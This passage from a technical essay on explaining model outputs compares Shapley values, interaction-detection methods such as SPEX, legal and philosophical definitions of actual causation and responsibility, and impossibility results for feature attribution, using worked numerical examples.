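The result holds under the marginal rule for leaving inputs out, however strongly the inputs depend on each other, but under the conditional rule it requires independent inputs. To test the marginal case, Kernel SHAP was run on an additive model trained on travel data. For the plotted feature, the estimated Shapley values lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

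However, Shapley values don't show whether a model is additive. A sum of two inputs worth 3 and 2 has the same Shapley values as a maximum of inputs worth 5 and 4. Bordt and von Luxburg add that an input can have a Shapley value of zero while taking part in several interactions, some positive and some negative.

Higher-order interactions are also harder to estimate when leaving out an input means averaging over data. In a test with 10 inputs and a checkerboard-shaped function, Bordt and von Luxburg could measure a three-way interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-way interaction but could not measure its size precisely, even with a million samples. With too few samples, false interactions appeared among smaller sets of inputs.

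### One OR term or a million dividends

Dividends describe a tied maximum very badly. If n men all score 5, the profit is $5 whenever at least one man is present. Describing this rule with dividends takes 2ⁿ − 1 nonzero numbers, because every nonempty set of men has a dividend of either 5 or −5. For 20 men, that is 1,048,575 dividends, which sum to 5.

However, a dividend is an AND term, which takes effect only when all the members of its set are present. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2025) also uses OR terms, which take effect when any member is present. Its example of an AND is the phrase "raining cats and dogs", which loses its meaning if one word is missing. For an OR, it gives a review that calls a film boring and disappointing, where either word is enough to make the review negative.

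If a function consists entirely of OR terms, their sizes are

I(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(N∖T)

where T runs over the subsets of S and N∖T is the full set of inputs without T. The calculation removes inputs from the full set, whereas the one for dividends adds them to the empty set. The 5-4-0 example has two OR terms: 1 if the first man is present, and 4 if either of the first two is. These are the layers of the runway rule. In general, a maximum of n positive inputs needs at most n OR terms, one for each layer.

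This also explains the two simple tests from the start. The scores from adding each input alone (5, 4 and 0) are the single-input AND terms, and the scores from removing each input (1, 0 and 0) are the single-input OR terms. Each test leaves out the terms that involve more than one input. The Shapley value splits every term equally among its inputs, so it is the same whether it is computed from the AND terms or the OR terms.

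OR terms are no better in general. A tied minimum is a single AND term but needs 2ⁿ − 1 OR terms. A function that is 1 when an odd number of inputs is present needs every possible term in both vocabularies, though it takes only a few words to describe. Bordt and von Luxburg give a more realistic example, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by a vote among the most similar past cases. They measured very high degrees of interaction in it, but a user can understand its decision by looking at the neighbours.

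Zheng and colleagues use both kinds of term. They divide a model's output into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the division that makes the list of terms as sparse as possible, a procedure they take from earlier work. They stress that the terms reproduce the model's output however the input is masked. That is weak evidence about how the model works, because AND terms alone can reproduce any function on all subsets of its inputs. It is more informative if only a few terms are needed, though the number needed also depends on which kinds of term the researcher allows.

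### Treating several inputs as one

Another way to handle interactions is to give the interacting inputs joint credit. In *Shapley Sets*, Sivill and Flach (2023) use the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃, with every input at 1 and a baseline of zero. The Shapley value gives each input 1. They consider this misleading because changing x₂ or x₃ has twice the effect of changing x₁. Their method gives 1 to x₁ and 2 to x₂ and x₃ jointly.

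To find the groups, the method tests whether two sets of inputs interact and, if they do, splits one set in half and tests again. For n inputs, this takes on the order of n · log n steps. It works well if the inputs form separate groups that don't interact with each other. In a maximum, though, any input can overtake any other, so they all belong to one group, which gets the whole $5. That is correct but doesn't show how much each input contributed. The inputs to a large network might also end up in one group, unless the user sets a threshold below which interactions don't count.

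Often the subject matter determines the groups instead. In *Why Groups Matter*, Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) consider a lender's credit model with one input for the number of payments less than three months late and another for the number more than three months late. The lender could instead record the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late. Both pairs of inputs contain the same information, so the combined credit for late payments should be the same.

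Adding up Shapley values fails this test. In their example, the model's output runs from 0 to 1 and is an S-shaped function of −10 + x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃. The first two inputs record late payments and have values of 0 and 40, and the third, which is unrelated, is 20. Either the 40 or the 20 is enough to bring the output close to 1, so each gets half the credit. Recording the payments the other way changes the inputs to 40, 40 and 20. Any one of the three is then enough, so each gets a third, and the total for late payments rises from half to two thirds.

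Treating the late payments as a single player gives them one half in both cases. Chen and colleagues prove that this group Shapley value stays the same under any reversible recoding within a group. The sum of the integrated gradients for late payments also stays the same under recodings like this one, which only add and rescale inputs, but that sum is 0.8.

For a maximum, a group's credit can likewise differ from the sum of its members' credits. Suppose three men score 5, 4 and 4. Their Shapley shares are 2.33, 1.33 and 1.33, so the two men who scored 4 get 2.67 between them. If those two are treated as one player, they get 2 between them and the winner gets 3. The Owen value, which divides a group's credit among its members, then gives them 1 each. This makes sense if the two are copies of one data column, but if they are separate people, it is hard to see why the winner should get more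 because they formed a group.

Zheng and colleagues trace such conflicts to interactions that include some members of a group but not all. They define a group's credit as the sum of its proportional shares of the terms that contain the whole group. With OR terms, the two men on 4 share the layer worth 4 with the winner, so they get two thirds of it, or 2.67, which equals the sum of their individual shares. With AND terms, they get −4 + 2/3 · 4 = −1.33. The group's credit thus depends on whether the function is written with OR or AND terms, even though the individual shares do not. Their explanation also doesn't cover the group Shapley value of 2, which differs from 2.67 because the group counts as one player instead of two when the layer is split.

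### Searching for the few combinations that matter

Until recently, methods that measured interactions could handle only about 20 inputs, because they listed every possible combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) raised this to about 1,000 by assuming that only a few combinations matter. The method masks many selections of words, sentences or image patches and records the model's output each time. The selections follow a pattern from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal. Each important combination changes the outputs in a distinct pattern, which a decoding algorithm uses to identify it.

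SPEX uses a third type of term, whose sign depends on whether an odd or even number of its inputs is masked. Kang and colleagues chose these parity terms because calculating them doesn't amplify small errors in the outputs, whereas calculating AND terms directly can. Users can then convert the results to AND terms, OR terms or Shapley values.

On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX predicted a language model's output on masked text up to 20% more accurately than methods that score single inputs. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", single-input methods gave positive credit to "never" and to "fails", while SPEX found that the two words work as a pair. In a photograph of a dog with a basketball, SPEX found negative interactions between different parts of the dog, which suggests that any one part would have been enough to show a dog was there.

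The main drawback is the number of model runs, about 20,000 for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs roughly a tenth as many. It relies on a pattern seen in the paper's tests: when a combination mattered, the combinations with one member fewer also mattered more than 80% of the time. Decision trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains a set of trees to imitate the model on masked inputs and reads the important combinations from the trees. The trees do worse when interactions don't have this nested structure.

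| Task | Inputs per example |
|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 to 512 words |
| Questions about Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA) | 64 to 128 sentences |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 256 to 512 words |
| Matching images with captions | 60 to 85 patches and words |

Across these tasks, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more accurate than a linear model with one number per input. It also kept improving with more runs after the linear model had stopped. Butler and colleagues used the linear model for comparison because SHAP had done much worse in the earlier tests, sometimes predicting masked outputs worse than a constant would. However, at the largest setting they tested, a 256-word review would take about 16,000 runs.

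These accuracy scores barely test how well the methods handle heavy redundancy. Both papers test their predictions on random masks that remove about half of the inputs. If a review states its verdict in ten separate words, any one of which would be enough, a random mask removes all ten only about once in 1,000 tries. Butler and colleagues used 1,000 test masks per example, so a method could miss this OR and hardly lose any accuracy. In parity terms, the OR would also be spread over 1,023 combinations, each with about a thousandth of the effect, whereas a sparse search looks for a few large effects. Smaller redundancies are easier to find. When Butler and colleagues treated a classifier's training images as the inputs, ProxySPEX identified near-duplicates as redundant.

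Where a causal graph is available, the exact algorithm that Witter and colleagues developed for do-Shapley values can also compute the Shapley interaction index.

There is less evidence that people can use the results. In HotpotQA, human annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX recovered these sentences better than two other interaction methods, and in one 128-sentence text its top three-way combination was exactly the three marked sentences. This shows that SPEX finds sensible combinations, but not that seeing them would help people understand a model better.

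In a debugging example, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and it answered wrongly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction among those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was reacting to the familiar version of the puzzle. The interaction is a more useful clue than a single word, but the example covers only one prompt, and the researchers interpreted the result themselves.

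ProxySPEX needs about 200 terms to keep its full accuracy. A long review has more words than that, but many of the terms involve several words and some have negative signs. Kang and colleagues warn that reading interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues say interactions are harder to parse than single-input scores.

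## Actual causes, sufficient causes and degrees of responsibility

Credit for pairs and larger sets shows how much inputs overlap, but an applicant who asks why a bank refused a loan usually wants to know what caused the refusal. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued over such questions, and they have found effects with more than enough causes especially difficult. They distinguish an actual cause, which caused a particular event ("faulty brakes caused this crash"), from whatever tends to cause events of that type ("faulty brakes cause crashes").

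### The but-for test

Under the standard legal test, A is a cause of an event if the event would not have happened but for A. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, notes that most of the recent definitions of actual causes, going back to the philosopher David Lewis in 1973, build on the same idea.

In the earlier example, the output is the maximum of two men's scores, 5 and 4, with baselines of zero. The first man's 5 is a but-for cause of the output being 5, because the output would have been 4 if he had scored nothing. The second man's 4 is not, because the output would have been 5 without it.

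Suppose there is a prize if the output is at least 4. Taking away either score leaves the other, which is high enough on its own, so neither score is a but-for cause of the prize. If both were taken away, though, there would be no prize. Halpern's example is a forest fire that starts after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, when either would have been enough. As a function, the fire is max(lightning, match) with both inputs at 1, and neither input is a but-for cause of the fire.

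This is the same failure as with removal scores, since the but-for test is a removal score with a yes-or-no answer.

### A necessary part of a sufficient set

One repair comes from legal theory. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré published a book on causation in the law in 1959. Lipton describes their account as centred on the but-for test, with separate treatment for cases in which two or more factors are each enough to produce the effect. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed his own test in 1985, building on a largely identical test by Hart and Honoré and on work by the philosopher J. L. Mackie, according to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*. Most scholars regard Wright's version as an improvement on Hart and Honoré's, according to Fumerton and Kress's *Causation and the Law* (2001).

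NESS, the test's usual name, stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, sets it out in roughly these steps:

- Choose a set of things that actually happened, including A.
- Check that the set is sufficient for the event.
- Check that the set is no longer sufficient without A.

A is a cause if at least one set passes both checks. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) defines the values of some variables as sufficient for an event if the event happens whatever values the other variables take.

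The first man's 5 and the second man's 4 are each sufficient for the prize, whatever the other man scores. If neither score is fixed, there might be no prize, so both scores are causes.

If each score can only be its actual value or zero, only the first man's score is a cause of the output being 5. His 5 is then sufficient by itself, and every sufficient set must include it, so the second man's 4 is never needed.

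Halpern objects that the test is unclear without a definition of sufficiency. Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for her death, which would make Claire's poisoning a cause. Wright answers that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that this condition adds nothing to sufficiency, because Pamela dies either way. Beckers thinks equations can define sufficiency if each one gives a variable's value in terms of its direct causes and works like one of Wright's causal laws.

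### Holding other facts at chosen values

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed another repair in 2001, which applies the but-for test after changing some of the other facts. To test whether the second man's 4 caused the prize, we set the first man's score to 0. There is then a prize if the second man scores 4 and none if he scores 0, so his score is a cause. By the same argument, the first man's score is also a cause.

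A second condition is that, with the changes in place, the event must still happen as long as the candidate cause keeps its actual value. The definition therefore correctly implies that the second man's 4 is not a cause of the output being 5. When he scores 4, the output is 5 only if the first man's score stays at 5, and then removing the 4 has no effect.

Halpern and Pearl tightened this condition in 2005 because of examples such as a prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. In fact, A loads the gun, B does not shoot and C does. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading is a cause of death, since it would have been decisive if B had shot and C had not. The 2005 version requires the event to happen even when only some of these changes are made. If only C's action changes, nobody shoots and the prisoner lives, so A's loading is no longer a cause.

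Halpern's stricter and simpler 2015 version allows other facts to be held fixed only at their actual values. Neither score is then a cause of the prize by itself, because the other score can't be set to zero. But changing both scores would remove the prize, so the two scores form one joint cause.

| Event | But-for test | Sufficient-set test | Halpern-Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Halpern-Pearl, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
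| The output is 5 | The 5 | The 5 | The 5 | The 5 |
| The output is at least 4 | Neither | The 5 and the 4 | The 5 and the 4 | Both as one joint cause |

Halpern sees an advantage in the 2015 version because it distinguishes the maximum from the minimum. If a fire needs both the lightning and the match, the function is a minimum, and each input is a cause by itself. Under the earlier versions, the same is true of the maximum, but under the 2015 version it is not.

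The two repairs often agree. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, gives conditions under which a definition based on Wright's test matches the Halpern-Pearl definition. All of Halpern and Pearl's examples meet these conditions.

All of these definitions require someone to choose an event. An attribution doesn't require this choice because it explains a number, and the number 5 corresponds to many events, one for each level the output reaches. Both men's scores caused the output to reach every level up to 4, but only the first man's score caused it to reach the levels above 4. The runway rule divides the output into these two layers.

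The choice of possible values also matters. If the second man could have scored 6, his 4 is a but-for cause of the output being exactly 5, because a 6 would have changed it. Halpern gives a similar example with two companies that release 100 and 60 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, where 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. The larger release is a but-for cause. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the smaller release is also a cause if the first company could have released 50 kilograms, because the fish would then have survived without the second company's 60. It is not a cause if the first company could only release 100 kilograms or nothing.

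### When the function does not determine the causes

Two situations can have the same function and the same inputs but different causes. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has decided not to poison it. The drinker survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, so survival is max(no poison, antidote) with both inputs at 1, as in the forest fire example. Yet Halpern expects most people to deny that the antidote caused the drinker to survive.

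The 2001 and 2005 definitions count the antidote as a cause, and the 2015 version makes it part of a joint cause. Halpern concluded in 2008 that equations alone are not enough, and proposed adding information about what is normal. A world in which the assassin does poison the coffee is arguably no more normal than the actual one, so it can't be used to show that the antidote mattered. An attribution that uses only the function and treats interchangeable inputs equally can't take this information into account, so it must give the antidote and the absence of poison half the credit each, as it does for the lightning and the match.

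The order of events can also break the tie. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test, although it is clearly the cause. A model with only the two throws can't distinguish them. Halpern and Pearl add two variables, one for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock doesn't hit it, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws, so her throw is a cause. No similar argument works for Billy's throw.

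Computer programs can have the same structure. A program that awards the prize might check the first score and stop if it is at least 4, without reading the second. Many programming languages evaluate "or" in this way. Another program might read both scores and take the larger. The two programs always give the same answer, but when the first one stops early, only the first man's score caused the prize. Sundararajan and colleagues deliberately rule out such distinctions by requiring that an attribution depend only on the function. That suits someone who wants to know how the prize depends on the scores, but it is less suitable for an engineer tracing what happened in one run.

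### Degrees of responsibility

These definitions only determine whether something is a cause. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number. If an input is a cause of an event, its degree of responsibility is

1/(1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the input decisive. If the input is not a cause, its responsibility is zero.

The first man's 5 has a responsibility of 1 for the output being 5 because it is already decisive, and the second man's 4 has a responsibility of 0. For the prize, each score becomes decisive after one change, removing the other, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. If n inputs tie for the maximum, each becomes decisive only after the other n − 1 are removed, so each has a responsibility of 1/n.

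Chockler and Halpern's main example is an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters is decisive and has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other voters have to change sides before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. The table compares these numbers with Shapley values computed from a baseline in which nobody supports the outcome.

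| Event | Responsibility of each cause | Shapley value of each cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prize for at least 4, scores of 5 and 4 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| n inputs tied, each enough | 1/n | 1/n |
| Two inputs, both needed | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Election won 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Election won 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| Parties of 3, 2 and 1 seats, four votes needed | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

Responsibilities need not add up to 1, and in the 6–5 election they add up to 6. For a maximum, however, adding up an input's responsibility over the levels of the output gives its Shapley value. Each man has a responsibility of 1/2 for the output reaching any level up to 4, and the first man has a responsibility of 1 for the levels from 4 to 5. The first man therefore gets 4 · 1/2 + 1 = 3 and the second man gets 2. This works for any maximum with non-negative inputs and zero baselines, because k + 1 is then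 the number of inputs that reach the level. It fails for a minimum. With inputs of 1 and 3, each input is decisive at every level up to 1, so each gets 1, which adds up to 2 when the output is 1.

Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition". Suppose one voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls a single vote, and both support the winner. If the first voter can split those votes, the second voter's responsibility is 1/2, because one change, an even split, makes the single vote decisive. Possible remedies include giving voters different weights, making responsibility fall faster as k grows, or counting how many different changes would make an input decisive. Halpern cites a 2010 study by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado as evidence that people's judgments of responsibility roughly match the formula. Halpern also cites a later study suggesting that people consider how many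 ways someone could become decisive.

Chockler and Halpern also define an agent's degree of blame as the responsibility the agent could expect to have, given what the agent knew. If only one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet and nobody knows which, the marksman who has it has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have none. But each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

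### Responsibility as an attribution method

Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, define a responsibility score called RESP for models that make yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the decision is 1, a refusal. To score an input, they replace its value with random ones, keep the other inputs fixed, and measure the average fall in the output. If the output falls, this average is the score. If it never falls, they look for a change to one other input that keeps the refusal but makes the first input matter, and divide the resulting average by 2. If no single change works, they try two changes and divide by 3, and so on. When several options that change the same number of inputs work, they take the one that gives the highest score.

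The averaging prevents odd explanations. In their example, a bank refuses Alice a loan, and the only customer with otherwise identical details who got one was born in Luxembourg. Changing Alice's birthplace to Luxembourg would reverse the decision, but changing it to almost anywhere else would not, so birthplace gets a very low score.

For the prize with scores of 5 and 4, suppose each score is equally likely to be its actual value or zero. Replacing one score alone never changes the output. If the other score is first set to zero, replacing the remaining score removes the prize half of the time, so RESP gives each score 1/2 divided by 2, or 1/4. SHAP gives each score 1/8, because it divides the difference between the actual output of 1 and the average output of 3/4 equally between the two scores. If the prize requires a 5, both methods give the first man 1/2 and the second man nothing.

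Bertossi and colleagues link the methods directly by proving that the average fall in the output when only one input changes, divided by the number of inputs, is a term in that input's SHAP score. It is the term for adding the input last. When the other inputs are enough to keep the output the same, this term is zero, and the whole SHAP score comes from adding the input to smaller sets.

They compared RESP, SHAP and a third method, based on the model's internal weights, as explanations of why a credit model with 23 inputs had classified 1,020 applicants as bad risks. The time since the last credit inquiry was the most common top reason under both RESP and the weight-based method, but it was never the top reason under SHAP. They measured the overlap between two top-four lists by dividing the number of shared inputs by the number of distinct inputs across both lists, so lists that share one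 input score 0.14 and lists that share two score 0.33. The average overlap was 0.28 between RESP and the weight-based method, 0.26 between RESP and SHAP, and 0.21 between SHAP and the weight-based method.

RESP treated the inputs as independent, while SHAP averaged over actual rows of data, so these results don't show that causal scores are better than Shapley values. Bertossi and colleagues had reasons for using different distributions. They prove that exact SHAP scores are intractable in general when the inputs are independent, and that RESP rarely works on actual rows, because few rows differ from a given applicant in only one or two inputs. They suspect that SHAP neglects the credit inquiries because of the distribution it used.

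The weight-based explanation is not a reliable standard either. For one applicant, changing either of the two inputs it listed first did not reverse the decision, but raising an external risk estimate from 61 to 81 did.

Redundancy also limited RESP. To save time, Bertossi and colleagues allowed at most one other change, which left 101 of the 1,020 applicants without an explanation. Allowing more changes would make the search much longer. Halpern proves that even under the 2015 definition, deciding whether a single value is a cause is NP-complete.

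On a second dataset, of card payments, they grouped each input's values into ranges. RESP's top reasons hardly changed between 10 and 500 ranges per input. SHAP's top reasons became more uniform as the ranges narrowed, because few payments then shared a range. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same weakness in the conditional rule when every value in the data is unique.

### Inputs that guarantee an output

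A separate line of work applies logic to models. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) looks for minimal sufficient sets of inputs. A set is sufficient if the actual values of its inputs guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are, and minimal if leaving out any member removes that guarantee. The paper calls an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

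When the inputs affect the output directly, this is Wright's test, because an input that is necessary to a sufficient set must belong to every minimal sufficient set inside it. They also define the opposite kind of set, a minimal set of inputs whose change could alter the output. With no intermediate variables, these sets are the causes under Halpern's 2015 definition. In the prize example, each man alone is a minimal sufficient set, and the only minimal set whose change could alter the result contains both men.

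If the output is a number, the user must choose a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same, which amounts to choosing the event. If the two men score 5 and 4, and each could have scored zero instead, only the first man is relevant when the tolerance is below 1. When the tolerance is exactly 1, an output of 4 counts as the same as 5, so both men are relevant.

Their criticism of SHAP uses a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1. One version has these outputs:

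| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output to explain is the 1 at (1, 1). When x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. If all four cases are equally likely, the average output is 0. It rises to 1 if we know only that x₁ is 1, and to 2 if we know only that x₂ is 1. The SHAP scores are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 2) = 0

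φ₂ = ½(2 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 1

The irrelevant input gets all the credit. A fixed baseline does not solve the problem. With a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ gets a share of 2 and x₂ gets 4.

Huang and Marques-Silva had published examples of this kind in 2023, but critics could call them artificial because they treated class labels as numbers. The 2024 paper proves that similar failures occur in yes-or-no models. For any number of inputs that is four or more, there is a model and a case in which an irrelevant input has the largest SHAP score. The paper also constructs models with smooth numerical outputs in which the relevant input gets a SHAP score of zero and the irrelevant one does not. The proofs show that such models exist, but not how often trained models behave this way.

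Létoffé and colleagues also cite work on correcting SHAP scores. One possible correction keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function, so that v(S) is 1 if the actual values of the inputs in S guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. Irrelevant inputs then always get zero and relevant ones get something. In the example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. For the prize, each man gets 1/2, the same as his degree of responsibility. For the output of 5, the first man gets everything, whereas the ordinary Shapley value splits the credit 3 to 2. But the corrected shares add up to 1, so they no longer measure how much each input changed the output.

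One defence of SHAP is that it measures something different from relevance. Kumar and colleagues interpret its scores as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average output. In the example, learning that x₂ is 1 rules out the output of −5, which is a reason to expect an above-average output. Relevance concerns what guarantees the actual output, so SHAP scores and relevance need not agree.

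This defence is sound as far as it goes, but it rules out the way many people read the scores. A user who takes x₁'s score of zero to mean that x₁ made no difference would be wrong, since changing x₁ to 0 changes the output from 1 to 3. The score is zero because a gain of 1 and a loss of 1 cancel out. Kumar and colleagues also point out that the average may not be a possible outcome. In this example it is 0, which the model never produces.

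Relevance also has drawbacks. It is all-or-nothing, and a guarantee has to hold for every possible value of the other inputs, however unusual. In an image network, unusual values of almost any pixel might change the result, so nearly every pixel could be relevant.

### Whether interacting causes have shares

In 1974 the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that when causes interact, there is no fact about how much each contributed. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count the bricks each man laid. If instead one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, no measurement of bricks and mortar will show how much of the wall is due to each. Lewontin was criticizing attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. The philosopher Elliott Sober developed the argument in 1988, distinguishing how much a cause contributed from how much difference it made. The question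 of how much a cause contributed has an answer when separate effects add up, as forces on an object do, but not in general.

Lewontin's argument implies that credit can be divided among the inputs of an additive function but not among those of a maximum. He could accept the uniqueness theorem for the Shapley value and still deny that the split describes anything in the world, because one of the theorem's requirements, symmetry, stipulates that a joint effect is divided equally.

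Some philosophers defend degrees of causation. In 2009, Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed deriving them from Wright's test by counting how often each factor is a necessary element of a sufficient set. In the parliament with parties of 3, 2 and 1 seats, three groups of parties can pass a bill. The largest party is necessary in all three, and each smaller party is necessary in one. Dividing these counts by their total of five gives shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The definition is clear, but the shares differ from the Shapley values, and it is hard to see what fact about the vote could show which is right.

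A more modest reply is that causes limit the possible shares without fixing them. With scores of 5 and 4, only the first man caused the output to rise above 4, so he should get that last unit. Both men's scores caused the output to reach 4, and the causes don't determine how to divide those four units. The first man's share could then be anything from 1 to 5, with the rest going to the second man. Path methods without backtracking allow exactly this range. On this view, (3, 2) and (5, 0) are both acceptable conventions.

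Kumar and colleagues use an argument by Peter Lipton about which causes people prefer to mention. A beetle grows longer wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. When asked why this beetle has long wings and another does not, people prefer to mention the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. Kumar and colleagues conclude that dividing the outcome among the temperature and the mutations is fundamentally at odds with how people explain.

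The Shapley value is partly consistent with Lipton's view. If the beetle has both mutations, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. But if it has only one, that mutation and the temperature get 1/2 each, even though the other mutation would have had the same effect.

The preference also depends on the comparison. If the other beetle has the same mutations but lives in the cold, the temperature is the only difference between them. If it lives at the same temperature but has neither mutation, the mutations are the only difference. Choosing a baseline means choosing this comparison, and the Shapley value gives all the credit to the temperature in the first case and to the mutations in the second. Lipton's argument is also about choosing which cause to mention, while the people in Lundberg and Lee's study had the different task of dividing money.

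### One notion of cause or several

Wright argues in *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability* that a single core sense underlies all our talk of causes. Wright takes this sense to be causation according to the laws of nature, and the sufficient-set test to be the way to analyse it. In *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, Wright (2021) treats legal responsibility and liability as separate issues. Applied to the prize, Wright's account would make both men's scores causes and leave the division of the money to other principles.

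Halpern argues that causes are relative to a model, and that different people can reasonably use different models. When a drunk 18-year-old dies in a car crash, a road engineer may focus on the sharp bend, a politician on the law that lets 18-year-olds drink, and a psychologist on a recent break-up. Each cause suggests a different way to prevent similar deaths. The same reasoning supports using several attribution methods, provided that the question each one answers is stated. Removal scores suit someone who can change only one input, and the sufficient-set test suits an auditor who wants to know whether an input played any part in a decision.

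The third position, which follows from Lewontin's argument, is to report causes and their interactions without dividing the credit. It is compatible with Wright's position, because two scores can both be causes of a prize even if there is no fact about how much of it each caused.

Some practical purposes don't require shares of credit. If an applicant has two faults, each enough for a refusal, the sufficient-set test lists both, so the applicant knows that correcting only one would not be enough.

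## What attributions cannot tell about a model

An applicant who knows what caused a refusal may also want to know what the model would do if something changed. They can't reliably work this out from attributions, because functions that behave very differently can have the same attribution.

With scores of 5 and 4 and a zero baseline, integrated gradients attributes 5 to the first score and 0 to the second, whether the model returns the larger score or always returns the first. If the second score then rises to 6, a model that returns the larger score outputs 6, while one that always returns the first still outputs 5. Someone who saw only the original output and attributions could not predict which would happen.

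The Shapley value distinguishes these two functions, because it gives the maximum (3, 2). However, it does not distinguish the maximum from the sum 0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂, which also equals 5 at these scores and has Shapley values of 3 and 2. Lowering the second score to 0 leaves the maximum at 5 but lowers the sum to 3.

### No better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues published in PNAS in 2024, shows the extent of this problem. Suppose a user wants to know whether raising an input slightly would raise or lower a model's output. A test based on an attribution uses the shares to choose one of the two answers. We can score the test by adding its worst success rate on models where the output rises to its worst success rate on models where it falls. A coin flip scores 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and always answering "rises" scores 1 + 0 =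 1.

The theorem is that no test based on a complete and linear attribution, such as integrated gradients or SHAP, can score more than 1 if the class of possible models is rich enough. The same limit applies to other uses of attributions, such as checking whether a model relies on a spurious input or finding what a person could change to get a better result.

The proof uses additive functions, where all the standard methods agree on the shares. One example is f(x) = x₁ + g(x₂), where g is 0 up to 3, falls to −0.5 at 3.5, and then rises with a slope of 1, reaching 0 again at 4. At (5, 4) the output is 5. The second input's share is g(4) − g(0) = 0, so the attribution is (5, 0). Replacing g with −g changes neither the output nor the shares, but near x₂ = 4 the first function rises with x₂ and the second falls. A test that uses only the attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls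 with x₂ must therefore give the same answer for both functions and be wrong about one of them.

The construction bends the function outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about. A deeper bend could give the second input any share, positive or negative, without affecting the slope near 4. The construction assumes that the model class contains functions that combine any behaviour near the input with suitable bends elsewhere, a condition that neural networks easily meet. It also assumes that the baseline, or some of the values that the method averages over, lies outside the neighbourhood. If the baseline for x₂ were 3.9, the share would be 0.1 for g and −0.1 for −g, and its sign would give the right answer.

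The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead people about trained models. But Bilodeau and colleagues note that researchers have already seen many such methods fail in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then answering it by running the model on relevant inputs. For the maximum, one extra run shows what happens when the second score rises to 6. Questions about a whole neighbourhood take more runs. If an input lowers the output at 1% of nearby points, 300 random points have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that simple repeated evaluation can do better than many complex attribution methods.

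This is convincing for anyone who can run the model and knows which input changes to test. It helps less with an image of 10,000 pixels, where a developer may have no idea which changes are worth testing. A rejected loan applicant usually can't run the lender's model at all.

### A positive share is not advice

The same gap between credit and advice appears with only one input. Kumar and colleagues use the model

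f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

where x is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the input's share is 2. That person might conclude that raising x further would help, but 2 is the highest output the model can give, and at x = 2 the output falls to 1.

There are no interactions here, and every complete method gives the same share. The share correctly measures the change from the average output to the person's output, but the person wants to know about a change from where they are now.

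Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley shares don't correspond to actions, even when the baseline is a desirable case, such as an applicant who got the loan. This is because changing one input to its baseline value is only one of the steps that the Shapley value averages. If an applicant has two faults, each enough for a refusal, each fault gets half the blame, but correcting only one would still leave the applicant refused.

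### Restricting the class of models

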